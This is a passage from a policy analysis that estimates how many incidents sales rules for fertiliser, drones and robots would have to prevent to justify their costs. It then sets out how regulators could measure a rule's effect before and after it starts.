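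The proposal also shows that the official fee may be only a small part of a rule's cost. The department expected farmers to pay from under $100 to $832 every five years and to spend about two hours registering, according to Farm Progress' *Ammonium nitrate vigilance stepped*. But the programme's total cost works out at roughly $1,100 a year for each expected buyer. Checks at the point of sale accounted for 55% to 80% of that total, and sellers would presumably have passed some of the expense on to farmers. CISA, the agency now responsible, still describes the rule as a proposal on its *Ammonium Nitrate Security Program* page.

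The National Academies' *Methods and Limitations of Regulatory Assessment* (2018) notes that the method doesn't show who pays and who gains, so a rule can break even while farmers bear the cost of protecting office workers. The method also doesn't account for attackers who switch to another weapon. The committee wanted the department to go further, for example by comparing specific rules in detail, and suggested studying how terrorists, businesses and customers respond to the rules.

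### A worked example for drones and robots

The same method works for consumer machines:

incidents to prevent each year = (annual sales × cost per sale) ÷ cost of one incident

Suppose a country sells one million drones a year and introduces an ID check that costs $10 a sale, including customers' and staff time. If a typical incident costs $50,000, the rule has to prevent 200 incidents a year to break even. The table changes one input at a time. All the figures are invented for illustration except the $6 million, which is the value the department assigns to a death.

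| Case | Annual sales | Cost per sale | Cost of one incident | Incidents to prevent each year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 1,000,000 | $10 | $50,000 | 200 |
| Half the sales | 500,000 | $10 | $50,000 | 100 |
| Twice the sales | 2,000,000 | $10 | $50,000 | 400 |
| Quick check | 1,000,000 | $2 | $50,000 | 40 |
| Vetting for a licence | 1,000,000 | $50 | $50,000 | 1,000 |
| Nuisance flight | 1,000,000 | $10 | $5,000 | 2,000 |
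| One death | 1,000,000 | $10 | $6,000,000 | About 2 |

Whether a rule is worth its burden depends mainly on the cost of the incidents it would prevent. A regulator can estimate annual sales to within a factor of two, and can estimate the cost per sale by timing a few hundred transactions. But an incident in which a drone kills somebody costs more than a thousand times as much as one in which a hobbyist's drone strays over a stadium, so the number of incidents the rule must prevent to justify its burden varies just as widely.

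The right figure for the harm per incident is an average of fatal cases and nuisance flights, weighted by how often each happens. Supporters of a rule will tend to use the fatal case alone, and opponents the nuisance flight. If one incident in 1,000 is fatal and the rest cost $5,000 each, the average is about $11,000 and the rule must prevent about 910 incidents. If one in 100 is fatal, the average is about $65,000 and the rule must prevent 154. Official counts of drone sightings don't sort incidents by severity, so they don't show how common fatal incidents are.

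For comparison, prison staff in England and Wales recorded about 1,500 drone incidents in a year. If the rule could prevent only incidents like these, 200 would be 13% of them, which is ambitious for an ID check that a smuggler can pass. Some of the people the rule turned away would also get a drone elsewhere. If three-quarters did, the rule would have to turn away 800 people, each of whom would otherwise have caused one incident, to prevent 200. Freylejer and Orr's estimates for methamphetamine imports suggest that three-quarters is plausible.

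The case against checks is much clearer for household robots. A $10 check on each of the nearly 20 million sold worldwide in a year would cost about $200 million, twice as much as the fertiliser rule. To break even, it would have to prevent 4,000 incidents costing $50,000 each, and nobody has reported widespread crime committed with robot vacuums.

If 50,000 humanoids are sold a year, a check on them would cost $500,000 and have to prevent only ten such incidents to justify its cost. But owners have so far misused very few humanoids, so the check may not prevent even ten.

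### What drone rules and import bans already cost

American drone owners pay little in direct charges. The $5 registration fee, spread over three years, comes to about $1.3 million a year for all registered drones. Owners also give up some privacy when their drones broadcast their position.

Bans place a heavier burden on the people they affect. Hobbyists in Beijing had to give up drones they had registered only months earlier. Farmers, researchers and emergency services there still need official approval, which may come too late for a rescue team that doesn't already have it.

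Built-in limits can cause similar delays. Under DJI's old no-fly zones, a fire crew or survey team with permission to work near an airport could lose hours waiting for the company to unlock its drone, and no regulator tracked the lost time.

The American import bans have so far placed little burden on users, but the burden will grow as the foreign models still on sale become outdated. Farmers will be unable to buy a new foreign drone that sprays better or lasts longer, unless its maker wins a conditional approval. The drone ban also covers new models of components such as batteries and motors, so repairs may become more expensive. A first-year estimate would therefore understate the burden.

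A robotics laboratory that has to buy domestic robots instead of new, cheap Chinese ones could easily pay several times as much, or buy fewer robots. As a rough comparison, ten Unitree R1 humanoids would cost about $43,500 at the Chinese price, while ten of 1X's NEO robots would cost $200,000 in the United States, though the two models aren't equivalent. Large companies such as Intel can pursue a waiver, but a small university department is unlikely to have the staff to do so.

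Lost time and choice are hard to price, but one way to try is a choice experiment, in which people choose between hypothetical purchases that differ in price and restrictions. *Willingness-To-Accept Pharmaceutical Retail Inconvenience* applied this method to the American rules on pseudoephedrine, which combine ID checks, quantity limits and behind-the-counter sales. A drone regulator could use it to learn whether buyers mind an ID check more than a week's wait for a licence.

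### What to measure before a rule starts

Governments could have avoided much of the uncertainty about precursor laws by planning the evaluations before the laws took effect. Regulators of drones or robots can still do this, and the most useful preparation is to collect baseline counts of incidents for at least two or three years.

The counts should separate prison deliveries, airport sightings, stadium incursions and injuries, and record how serious each was and whether the machine came from a shop, came from a private seller or was home-built. Prison incidents in England and Wales fell by 13% in the year to March 2026. If a sales rule had started in April 2025, people would probably have credited it for the fall, and only earlier figures could show whether the fall was unusual.

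Baseline counts also show in advance whether an evaluation could detect the effect. Counts of independent events vary by roughly the square root of their size. With 3,000 incidents in the two years before a rule, a 5% fall would mean 150 fewer in the two years after. Chance alone could easily produce a difference of about 76, so a 5% fall would be barely detectable, while a 20% fall would be clear. In a city with 60 incidents a year, even a real 20% fall might be indistinguishable from chance. These figures are optimistic, because a single smuggler may be behind many incidents, which would make the counts vary more.

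The evaluation also needs comparison areas. A national government could start the rule in some regions a year before the others, choosing the first regions at random so that they aren't just the places with the worst problems. It should avoid starting other drone rules on the same day, as happened in Beijing in May 2026. It should also monitor neighbouring regions, because a fall in misuse in one region and a rise next door would suggest that misusers had moved.

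Regulators can use enforcement records to tell a bad rule from one that nobody applied. The National Academies committee suggested using participation rates and the results of audits, inspections and mystery shopping. For a drone rule, these would show what share of shops checked ID, how many buyers they turned away, and how many hours police spent on the reports. They would also replace guesses about the cost per sale with real figures.

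The law should set a review date and say what the review will decide. Three years would allow time to collect enough data without leaving a failed rule in place for a decade. The committee wanted rules that policymakers could revise, and thought it easier to tighten a loose rule than to make wholesale changes, which is a reason to start with the milder option where the evidence is weak. The committee also warned against making policy in the rush after an attack, when nobody has time to collect baseline data.

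Before the rule starts, the regulator should publish the number of incidents the rule must prevent each year for its benefits to match its burdens. If that number is 200 and the comparison areas suggest that the rule is preventing 20 a year, there would be good grounds to repeal it at the review.
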